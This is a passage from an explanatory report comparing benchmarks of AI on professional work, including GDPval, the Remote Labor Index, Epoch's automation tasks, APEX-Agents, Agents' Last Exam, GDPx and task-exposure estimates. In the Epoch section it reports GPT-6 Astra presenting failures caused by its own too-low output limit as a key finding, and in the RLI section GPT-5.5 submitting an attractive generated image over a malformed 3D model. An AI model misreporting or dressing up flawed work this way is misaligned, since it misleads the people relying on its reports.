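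Based on these ratings, roughly 82% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, more than twice the share that won or tied, and a little under 2% were catastrophic. GPT-5 won or tied 39% of comparisons, and about 71% of the 61% it lost were at least acceptable, which adds another 43 points. This estimate assumes that everything that won or tied was usable, which may not be true where the professional's work was also poor.

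### More effort, better instructions and less context

OpenAI ran o3 and GPT-5 with low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Both models did better with more effort.

Better instructions also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. More than half of its PDFs had contained black squares where a character failed to display. OpenAI wrote a prompt that told the model to turn every page into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and compare the files with the request before submitting them. GPT-5 then looked at its own documents in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. OpenAI also tried having GPT-5 make four attempts and pick the best. None of this required a new model, so the 2025 scores partly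 reflect how well OpenAI had set the models up.

In a third experiment, OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

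This experiment is also relevant to the MIT study, whose assignments include all the information needed. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* concluded from GDPval that AI can already handle discrete, well-defined projects when it has all the necessary context. It is debatable how much office work fits that description. Experts rated 89% of the GDPval requests as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 3% as overspecified. But OpenAI acknowledges that much of the work can come before there is a request. For example, a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

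### From a hundred times faster to 1.12 times

OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. These figures compare a professional's time and wages with the model's running time and what OpenAI charges for it. They leave out the work a person has to do before and after the model runs, as both the announcement and Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out.

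The paper has a more realistic calculation. A professional takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, and GPT-5 takes about four and a half. But an expert needs 109 minutes to review the result. If it isn't as good as a professional's, which happens 61% of the time, the expert does the whole task from scratch. The expected time is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. The cost falls by a similar factor, 1.18. With GPT-4o the same calculation gives about 464 minutes, so an expert who tried it first would lose an hour.

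| Model | Model alone: speed | One try, then do it yourself: speed | Keep trying: speed | Keep trying: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.63× |

Values above 1 mean the expert saves time or money. The last two columns assume that the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the savings, since a person would improve the prompt after a failure and review the next attempt faster. But it may also overstate them, because if some tasks are beyond a model, each new attempt will only add another 109 minutes.

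The strictest assumption is that the expert throws away anything worse than a professional's work, when in practice people fix drafts. If the expert also accepted work that was only usable, and GPT-5 produced acceptable work 82% of the time, the expected time would be about 185 minutes, a little less than half of the original 404. But the calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, and one of those could outweigh all the time saved.

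### Scores since 2025

Scores rose quickly after the first release. By December 2025, the figure under discussion was 70.9%, which Arora (2025) examined in *GDPVAL*, a post about the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also titled *GDPval*, reported updated results in which several models scored above 50% and the best won or tied about 74% of comparisons with industry experts. The poster describes the same method as the 2025 paper, with professionals comparing unlabeled deliverables on the gold subset.

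Some scores with the GDPval name come from automated graders instead of experts. OpenAI has an automated grader that anyone can submit work to, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own automated variant called GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA results don't belong in the same series as the 47.6% and 74% from expert graders. An automated grader can be useful for ranking models cheaply, but it may share biases with the models it grades, and no professional has confirmed that the work would be good enough.

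A win-or-tie rate can't go above 100%, so a score of 74% also leaves the test limited room to measure further improvement. Two models that nearly always beat the same professional will get nearly the same score, even if one is better. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professional's deliverables with the work of increasingly strong models. The test could then still compare models with each other, but the score would no longer show how AI compares with a person.

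### A test built by one of the competitors

OpenAI chose the occupations, hired the task writers and graders, and used its own models to screen the tasks for errors. It also sells some of the models in the ranking, so each of the many small decisions it made could unintentionally favor its own products.

OpenAI's test put a competitor's model, Claude, first, which would be an unlikely result if the test were rigged in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI also made an extra effort to show Claude at its best. It used the version in Anthropic's own app, which had a new feature for creating files, and Claude did especially well on files. Adding the five points that GPT-5 gained from a better prompt would have brought GPT-5 to about 44%, still behind Claude.

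But the reply works better for the first results than for later ones. OpenAI reported that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its performance on GDPval would improve, and it did. Such training may make a model better at office work in general, or it may teach it what GDPval graders like. We can't tell which from a higher score alone. OpenAI's competitors can also train on the 220 requests and their reference files, now that these are public. The 1,100 unpublished tasks would make a good check if OpenAI had experts grade new models on those as well.

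### The same models in the MIT study

Mertens and colleagues call GDPval the closest comparison to their work. They tested six of its seven models, all except Grok 4. They plot a separate curve for each model but give numerical estimates for groups of models, so the closest numerical comparison for a model's GDPval score is the MIT estimate for models of similar size and age. The table uses assignments that take a person five hours, the median length in GDPval's gold subset.

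| Model | GDPval: win-or-tie rate | MIT group | MIT: minimally sufficient or better | MIT: average or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | Large, 2023–24 | 57% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | Large, 2025 | 64% | 54% |
| o3 | 35.2% | Large, 2025 | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | Large, 2025 | 64% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Large, 2025 | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Large, 2025 | 64% | 54% |

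The MIT percentages are higher and much closer together. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the GDPval score more than triples, while the MIT estimate at average quality rises by only eight points. This is partly because the MIT group of 14 large models from 2025 includes some weaker than any of the five in the table, which lowers the group's estimate. The difference in tasks probably explains more. GPT-4o could write a decent page of text, which was all the MIT tasks required, but a GDPval task may also require it to read a spreadsheet and build a slide deck. A model that can't produce the right file loses the comparison even if its text is fine.

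The MIT study and GDPval report similar figures that aren't equivalent. In the MIT study, 49.7% of answers were at least as good as an average worker's. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as a professional in 47.6% of comparisons. These results don't amount to two independent findings that AI is about as good as a person half of the time.

The MIT and GDPval percentages are close by coincidence. The MIT figure is an average over 41 models, some of them small and from 2023, while the GDPval figure is for the best of seven. If OpenAI had averaged over a similar mix, its result would have been far below 47.6%, since even GPT-4o scored only 12.5%. MIT evaluators also had to compare the AI's work with what they remembered of an average worker, while GDPval graders had an actual document by a carefully selected professional. It's easier to match a vague memory of a colleague's work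 than a good example of it on the same screen.

In some respects, though, GDPval is more lenient than the MIT study. A rough estimate from OpenAI's severity ratings is that about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable. The MIT estimate for large models from 2025 is 64%, and the MIT trend for frontier models alone gives about 68% for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. In GDPval, GPT-5 had web search, software for creating files and no 700-word limit, all of which should have helped. The experts who rated its failures also only had to decide that a document "could be used", and some may have said this of documents that needed a few corrections. The MIT study counted answers that needed the same corrections as failures.

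## Tests of whole projects with files and tools

The MIT assignments contain all the information a model needs, and GDPval's requests come with the relevant files attached. Some other tests leave more of the work to the AI. It may have to find two numbers among more than a hundred files, or use animation software for hours before it has anything to deliver. These tests use agents, which are models connected to software, called a harness, that lets them take one action after another, such as opening a file, running a program and checking the result. The harness affects how well the model does.

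Top scores on these tests in autumn 2026 ranged from 12% to about 75%, although the tests had several models in common. The range depends heavily on how the designers chose the tasks and defined success.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, developed the Remote Labor Index (RLI). It consists of 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Many involve design, architecture, video or audio. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers paid freelancers $41 on average for a sample of their work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. One of the longest, described in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), took the freelancer 60 hours and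 involved turning photographs of a set of earbuds into a 3D model and five product animations.

Three graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The AI's work must also satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does. Unlike GDPval's graders, these graders know which version is the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, which are checklists of each project's specific requirements. They found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall judgment.

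In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the set. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. With so few successes, the order of the models means little. The projects Manus completed were mostly cheap, worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones.

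The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, far more than the 71% in GDPval. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. The graders also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, compared with more than an hour for each GDPval comparison. Eleven minutes is enough to notice a missing video, but it may be too short to judge work that is close to acceptable.

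### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026, the best completion rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 achieved this rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the results first came out, Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), reported 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the July figures probably understate what AI can do now.

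Some of the increase came from a better setup. According to Brand and Burnham, the earliest agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The agents tested in July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the agent that wrote the draft then revised it. We can't tell how much of the increase came from better models without rerunning the 2025 models under these conditions.

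The comparison between the three July models is fairer, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The $150 limit is three-quarters of what the median freelancer charged, and about five out of six attempts failed. A client who also paid for the failed attempts could easily spend more on AI than on a freelancer.

Failed projects could look convincing at first. In one, the client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the original emerald-cut one, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. It used an image generator to make an attractive image, but its 3D model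 of the room was malformed and had no surface textures.

Cases like these are hard to grade automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier models. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. To catch the bathroom trick, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry, and AI models that struggle to use such software for the projects also struggle to use it for grading. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

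### Work that an employer would otherwise give to its staff

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do Epoch's own work. In October 2026 it released the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and experiment design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

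Epoch scored the results against rubrics based on what it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at work that requires judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed too much into a chart.

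The results include no successes partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It removed one, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Eleven tasks from one research organization also can't represent office work in general. But Epoch's staff know exactly what they would accept from a colleague, which an outside grader has to guess.

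### How most of the points can still make a failed delivery

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

As an invented example, suppose the experiment had 1,000 runs. The model under test ran out of space in 220 of them and answered correctly in 546 of the other 780. Its accuracy was 70% on the runs it finished, but counting every run would lower that to 55%. It would also make the model appear to fail to answer often, when the experimenter had cut it off.

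Now suppose the rubric has ten requirements:

- The experiment addresses the question, uses suitable models and has good test questions.
- The code works, the runs finish and the raw results are saved.
- The calculations are correct and the chart is clear.
- The settings give every model a fair chance, and the conclusions follow from the evidence.

GPT-6 Astra's work could score 80% by meeting the first eight requirements and failing the two in the last line. Epoch still couldn't use the report, because its main conclusion is wrong. Someone would have to raise the limit, repeat the runs and rewrite the findings.

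The 80% still reflects useful work. The code and the test questions are good, and an experienced researcher who spots the problem can fix it by changing one number and running everything again. The work may save them a day. But it could do real harm if a manager sees a working program and a clear chart and doesn't check the settings.

### Finding the right information among irrelevant files

APEX-Agents tests AI on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers. To create realistic files, teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). They took roles such as partner and analyst, sent each other messages and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. The benchmark has 480 tasks set in 33 of these simulated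 workplaces, which contain an average of 166 files each.

A typical task is much smaller than an RLI project. In one, the agent has to work out a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its annual earnings per share. The agent has to take the price from a valuation model and the earnings from the right year's accounts, and reply with a single number. Most of the work is finding the two figures, which would be in the assignment in the MIT study. When other experts did a sample of 96 tasks from scratch, they took 1.37 hours per task on average. About 88% of the tasks need only a written reply, and the rest need a new or edited file.

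Each task averages about four criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each criterion separately. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, a much better record than RLI's automated judge has. But RLI's judge has to decide things like whether a client would like a ring, which is harder than checking whether a reply contains the right ratio.

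In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the eight agents tested, passing 24.0% of tasks. It met 39.5% of the criteria on average, so some failed attempts were partly right. The agents were inconsistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, but over eight attempts it passed 40.0% at least once and only 11.0% every time.

By autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 68.6%. These results link to a revised version of the test, 1.1, so the revision may account for some of the rise from 24.0%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which ran the test independently, notes that the public leaderboard uses the maximum reasoning effort, while its own experiments used each model's default.

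### Specialist projects that a program can grade

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, grouped O*NET's mainly digital occupations into 55 fields and asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The team turned these into 1,490 task instances. Some require an agent to lay out a circuit board or analyze brain scans, and about a third of the public ones mainly use graphical software such as 3D modeling programs.

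Human grading would be slow and expensive at this scale, so the team wrote programs to check most of the results. In many tasks, the work must meet a condition before it can earn any points. For instance, an agent that writes instructions for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the instructions are. This prevents unusable work from earning a high score, at least where the task's designers foresaw the problem.

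However, a program can grade only work that has a checkable result. Sun and colleagues would reject a task such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. This requirement excludes much of the open-ended work that was hardest for Epoch's models.

In June 2026, the best combination of model and harness was GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, which fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. The harness also affected results. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 20.4% in Cursor, a coding program from another company.

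Version 1.1 has a different set of 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate in November 2026, 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, only four tasks fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4%.

### Valuable work that the best models usually fail

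*GDPx*, released in early November 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has the lowest scores of the autumn tests. Fourteen specialized data companies wrote its 206 tasks, which come from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law, quantitative trading and AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12.0%, and GPT-6 Astra had 9.6%.

In *GDPx*, their launch post, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they wanted tasks hard enough to leave room to distinguish between future models. They argue that writing a finance task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time takes expertise, because the task has to be hard for the right reasons and not just unfair. In finance and law, where answers normally get no partial credit, nearly every model scored exactly zero.

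Safety filters also lower some scores. Developers block certain requests about biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, and GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. This scoring makes sense for a customer who needs the work done, but it understates what the model could do without the filter.

By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the record to 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Fable 5.2's score is nearly twice the 8.5% that Fable 5.1 scored at launch.

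### Why the same model can score 12% and 74%

Three models from the same season took several of these tests, so differences between models explain little of the range.

| Test, autumn 2026 | What the percentage counts | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Tasks passed | 73.5% | 68.6% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Average score, with partial credit | 71.6% | – | 73.1% |
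| Epoch Automation Reports | Rubric requirements met | – | 65% | 65% |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Tasks passed | 43.4% | – | 42.6% |
| GDPx at launch | Overall score, with no partial credit in finance or law | 12.0% | 8.5% | 9.6% |

A dash means that the sources above give no figure for that model.

Partial credit alone accounts for a gap of about 30 points in Agents' Last Exam, where the same work by GPT-6 Astra earns either 73.1% or 42.6%. We can use the two figures to work out how close the failures came. Every passed task counts as 100%, so

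average score = pass rate + (1 − pass rate) × average score on failed tasks.

Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks and averaged 77.4% of the points, so it earned 58% of the points on the tasks it failed (0.774 = 0.459 + 0.541 × 0.58). By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Flash earned about 20% on failed attempts in APEX-Agents in January. Epoch accepted none of the work on its tasks, so its 65% average is also the average for failures.

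These figures don't measure how much work remains. A financial model that earns 58% of the points may need one corrected formula, or its author may have misunderstood the business, in which case it's quicker to start again. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach, which are usually harder to fix than a typing error.

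Opus 5.5 passed 73.5% of tasks in APEX-Agents but scored 12.0% in GDPx, mainly because GDPx's tasks are harder. Partial credit can't explain the gap. APEX-Agents consists entirely of law, banking and consulting tasks, and nearly every model failed GDPx's tasks in law and finance. The typical APEX-Agents task takes an expert an hour or two and ends in a short reply. Both benchmarks were designed to be hard for AI, but APEX-Agents was designed using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while GDPx had to be hard for much stronger ones.

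The tests also differ in what counts as a pass. An APEX-Agents reply passes if it meets about four specific criteria, even if a partner at a law firm would want it rewritten. An RLI project has to satisfy a client in every respect, including some that nobody wrote down. A model could score 75% on a test like APEX-Agents while clients still sent back most of its freelance projects for changes.

As in the MIT study, the AI gets no feedback from the person who wants the work. Brand and Burnham point out that this is true of RLI, APEX-Agents and GDPval. A client's first comment might save a failed project, but agents also don't have to deal with clients who change their minds.

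### Tests from companies that sell data

Several of the organizations behind these tests could gain financially from them. Mercor and Scale AI supply data to AI developers, as does Snorkel AI, which helped fund Agents' Last Exam. GDPx's 14 partners are also data companies, and SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the newsletter in which it published the results. Unlike AI developers, who benefit when their own models score well, data suppliers benefit when models fail at valuable work, because developers may then pay for examples of it.

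That incentive could affect which tasks a company chooses, even if it reports every score honestly. Outsiders can check that choice best when the tasks are public. Mercor, for example, released all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their rubrics and model answers. But developers can train on public tasks, including GDPval's public tasks. RLI avoids this by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private, but that makes its results harder to check.

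Mercor has some evidence of how large the problem could be. It wrote 100 new questions for BrowseComp, an existing public test of finding obscure information online. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original test and 73.0% on an extended set that includes the new questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, fell from 85.8% to 48.2%. Mercor's questions may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had learned the old ones. Mercor also has a commercial interest in this result because its business is supplying new tasks.

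### Should a test represent the whole economy?

Sun and colleagues used O*NET to choose their fields, and OpenAI chose GDPval's industries by their share of GDP. Kan and colleagues think both methods are a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors where the most capable models are worth their high price. They add in their November update that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many ordinary tasks. They therefore think a test of frontier models should concentrate on chip design or quantitative trading and leave out fields such as government and real estate.

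This is a sensible way to find the best model for the most demanding work. A model that can design a better chip could be worth billions, far more than a slight improvement at booking meetings. If most of a test is easy office tasks, progress on the hard ones barely affects the score.

As an invented example, suppose 90% of the tasks in an economy are routine and AI succeeds at 70% of them, but at only 12% of the rest. AI would score about 64% on a representative test. If its success rate on the hard tasks doubled to 24%, that score would rise by only about one point. SemiAnalysis's test would show the improvement immediately, but its 12% would greatly understate how much of the economy's work AI can do.

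Anyone who wants to know how AI may affect workers needs the representative figure, because few people design chips and many work in the offices that GDPx leaves out. The price of Fable 5.2 is a weak reason to ignore those workers' tasks. If a task isn't worth the price of the best model, an employer can use a cheaper one, and the worker's job changes just the same. Choosing fields by expected impact also makes the test depend on a forecast. If AI turns out to matter most in insurance, GDPx won't show it, because it has no insurance tasks.

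Sun and colleagues also argue for broad coverage because developers improve what they can measure. When they sorted 16 major earlier tests into their 55 fields, 13 fields had no test. Work in those fields could remain difficult for AI partly because nobody was checking progress on it.

The mix of tasks in version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam doesn't reflect how many people work in each field. It has 19 tasks in computing and mathematics and only two in law. RLI found that O*NET fitted freelance work poorly, so it used Upwork's categories instead. It then left out work that involves teams or talking to the client, and ended up with 23 of the 64 categories. The average score on either test depends on which projects its designers could find and grade, so it doesn't measure the share of all professional or freelance work that AI can do.

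## Exposure estimates: judging from task descriptions what AI could help with

The tests described so far are slow and expensive because somebody has to write each task, run the models and grade the results. Exposure estimates rely on task descriptions alone, so researchers can cover all of O*NET at little cost. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) did so in *GPTs are GPTs*. In the title, GPT means both the type of model behind ChatGPT and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention with uses throughout the economy, such as printing or the steam engine.

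### How a task gets its label

The raters imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and access to OpenAI's most powerful LLM. According to the rubric, this LLM can take in only about 2,000 words of context and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The raters then decide whether the worker could finish the task in half the time with equivalent quality. Quality is equivalent if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped. There are four labels:

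- E0 means no exposure. The LLM saves less than half the time or lowers the quality, or the task needs a lot of contact in person.
- E1 means direct exposure. The LLM alone can halve the time, for example by translating a text or editing code.
- E2 means that the LLM alone isn't enough, but software built on it could halve the time, for example by searching a company's own documents.
- E3 means that the worker would also need AI that can view or create images, for example to read a scanned form. In their analyses, Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 with E2.

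The software for E2 doesn't have to exist as long as it is "easy to imagine", which is a loose standard. For example, the rubric labels negotiating contracts E2 because each side could write down its point of view and have an LLM resolve the dispute, though according to the explanation, many people would first have to accept such a tool. Some E1 labels are generous too. Computer scientists' task of applying theoretical expertise to create new technology gets an E1 on the grounds that the model has already learned the theory.

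Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters find it easy to apply, and they set it fairly high because they expected actual time savings to be smaller than estimated.

Both people and an early version of GPT-4 applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly labeled O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks and can belong to several occupations, and they usually didn't know which occupations an activity came from. For example, the activity of executing sales or other financial transactions includes both casino cashiers cashing checks at a window and online merchants emailing confirmations, although an LLM can help much more with the emails. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks and was shown the occupation for each.

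The contractors knew what LLMs could do, but most had never done the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who work in each occupation or know its tasks well.

### An occupation scored by hand

Three formulas turn the labels into a score for an occupation:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label, counting E3 tasks as E2. Core tasks usually count twice as much as supplemental ones. Suppose a receptionist at a veterinary clinic has five tasks.

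| Task | Type | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reminder letters to pet owners | Core | 2 | E1 |
| Summarize an animal's past treatments from the clinic's database | Core | 2 | E2 |
| Enter results from scanned laboratory reports | Core | 2 | E3 |
| Hold animals still during examinations | Core | 2 | E0 |
| Water the plants in the waiting room | Supplemental | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 9. Counting only the letters gives α = 2/9, or 22%. Adding the database and the scanned reports gives ζ = 6/9, or 67%. Counting those two tasks at half credit gives β = (2 + 0.5 × 4)/9, or 44%. The share of the receptionist's tasks that is exposed, by weight, therefore ranges from less than a quarter to more than half depending on the formula.

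None of the formulas accounts for how long each task takes. If the receptionist spends half the day holding animals and splits the rest equally among the other four tasks, weighting tasks by time would lower β from 44% to 25%. Eloundou and colleagues noticed a similar problem with barbers, who scored as fairly exposed, presumably because their task list includes paperwork as well as haircuts. Weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings didn't significantly change the overall findings.

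### From 3% of workers to 49%

The most quoted results use β. About 80% of US workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and about 19% are in occupations where at least 50% are. The other two formulas give very different numbers.

| What counts as exposed | Average share of tasks, human raters | Average share of tasks, GPT-4 | Workers in occupations at about 50% or more |
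|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone (α) | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| Added software at half weight (β) | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| Added software at full weight (ζ) | 47% | 56% | 49% |

The 3% and 49% come from the human ratings. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, has slightly lower figures of 1.8% of jobs for LLMs with simple interfaces and just over 46% with added software.

β counts an E2 task as half a task, so an occupation with every task labeled E2 would score only 50%. The 19% therefore isn't literally the share of workers who could do half of their tasks in half the time. The half weight is a rough allowance for the cost of building and adopting the software, and nobody measured that cost.

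Most of the gap between 3% and 49% depends on software that was new or hypothetical in 2023. Some of that software now exists. For instance, the agents in APEX-Agents search a company's files, which the rubric gave as one example of added software.

### How often the raters agreed

GPT-4 and the human raters gave almost the same average for α, 14% and 15%, but they mostly chose different tasks. They agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether an LLM alone was enough, while two raters who each picked about 15% of the tasks at random would agree on about 75%. We calculate from these figures that only about a third of the tasks that one labeled E1 also got an E1 from the other.

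They agreed much better, relative to chance, on the broader question of whether AI could help at all, with or without added software. The agreement rate was similar, 82.1%, but raters choosing at random would have agreed only about half the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.65 for this question and 0.22 for the question about an LLM alone.

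Disagreements often involved tasks like meetings, where several people would have to change their habits, or counseling, where people expect human judgment or empathy. GPT-4's labels also depended on the wording of its prompt. When the researchers changed the wording slightly, only 76% of tasks kept the same label.

### What a 10% threshold lets in

Mertens and colleagues used a screen with a 10% threshold, which kept 62.6% of O*NET tasks for a text-only LLM. In the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, the share for an LLM alone was 14%.

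Suppose a home inspector spends five hours examining a house and an hour and a half writing the report. If an LLM halves the writing time, it saves 45 minutes out of six and a half hours, or 11.5%. The task passes the MIT screen but falls well short of the 2023 definition of exposure. The MIT rubric similarly places running a scientific experiment in the 10% to 25% band, because an LLM can help document the procedure. It places drafting a report that an expert must finish in the 25% to 50% band.

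The threshold explains only part of the difference between 14% and 62.6%. The MIT team described an LLM that could handle up to 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, about 50 times as much text as in the 2023 rubric. The team also asked GPT-4 to allow for near-future technology. Both changes should raise the ratings. Counting only the MIT tasks with savings above 50% would make the thresholds match, but these other differences would remain.

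If a model writes a home inspector's report perfectly, it passes the MIT test, but a person still has to spend five hours inspecting the house.

### What the MIT results reveal about the screen

The screen seems to have let in few tasks that AI can't help with. MIT evaluators later scored AI answers to the selected tasks, and about nine in ten answers scored at least 4. A score of 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing. This is only a rough check on a predicted time saving, because nobody timed the editing, and a useful draft can take nearly as long to fix as to write from scratch.

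The screen removed 7,018 tasks, and no worker saw an AI answer to any of them, so the scores can't show how many it wrongly dropped. Because the team selected tasks by what a text-only model could do, it may have dropped some that depend on photographs or drawings, which newer models can handle. The researchers could check this by testing a random sample of the dropped tasks, although many would have no part that a model could do in text.

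High exposure also doesn't guarantee that AI output will be usable without edits. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that legal occupations average 0.49 on the 2023 β scores, well above the 0.345 for all occupations. But in the July MIT data, legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, 49.8%. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only about 120 assignments, but it fits the earlier example of the medical chronology, which saved the paralegal an hour and still needed a correction.

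Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* argues that nobody can know whether current exposure estimates are correct, because the predictions can't yet be compared with evidence. This is a fair warning about using the estimates to forecast jobs, but researchers can already test the claim that AI can halve the time a task takes. They could give some workers an AI tool, have others do the same task without it, and compare the times and the quality of the work.

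### When newer models rate the same tasks

When human raters labeled tasks for the 2023 study, the models available to the public were from the GPT-3.5 family. Their ratings are now badly out of date, but Mouchel and colleagues point out that in 2026 researchers were still using them to study employment. The obvious remedy is to have a newer model rate the tasks again.

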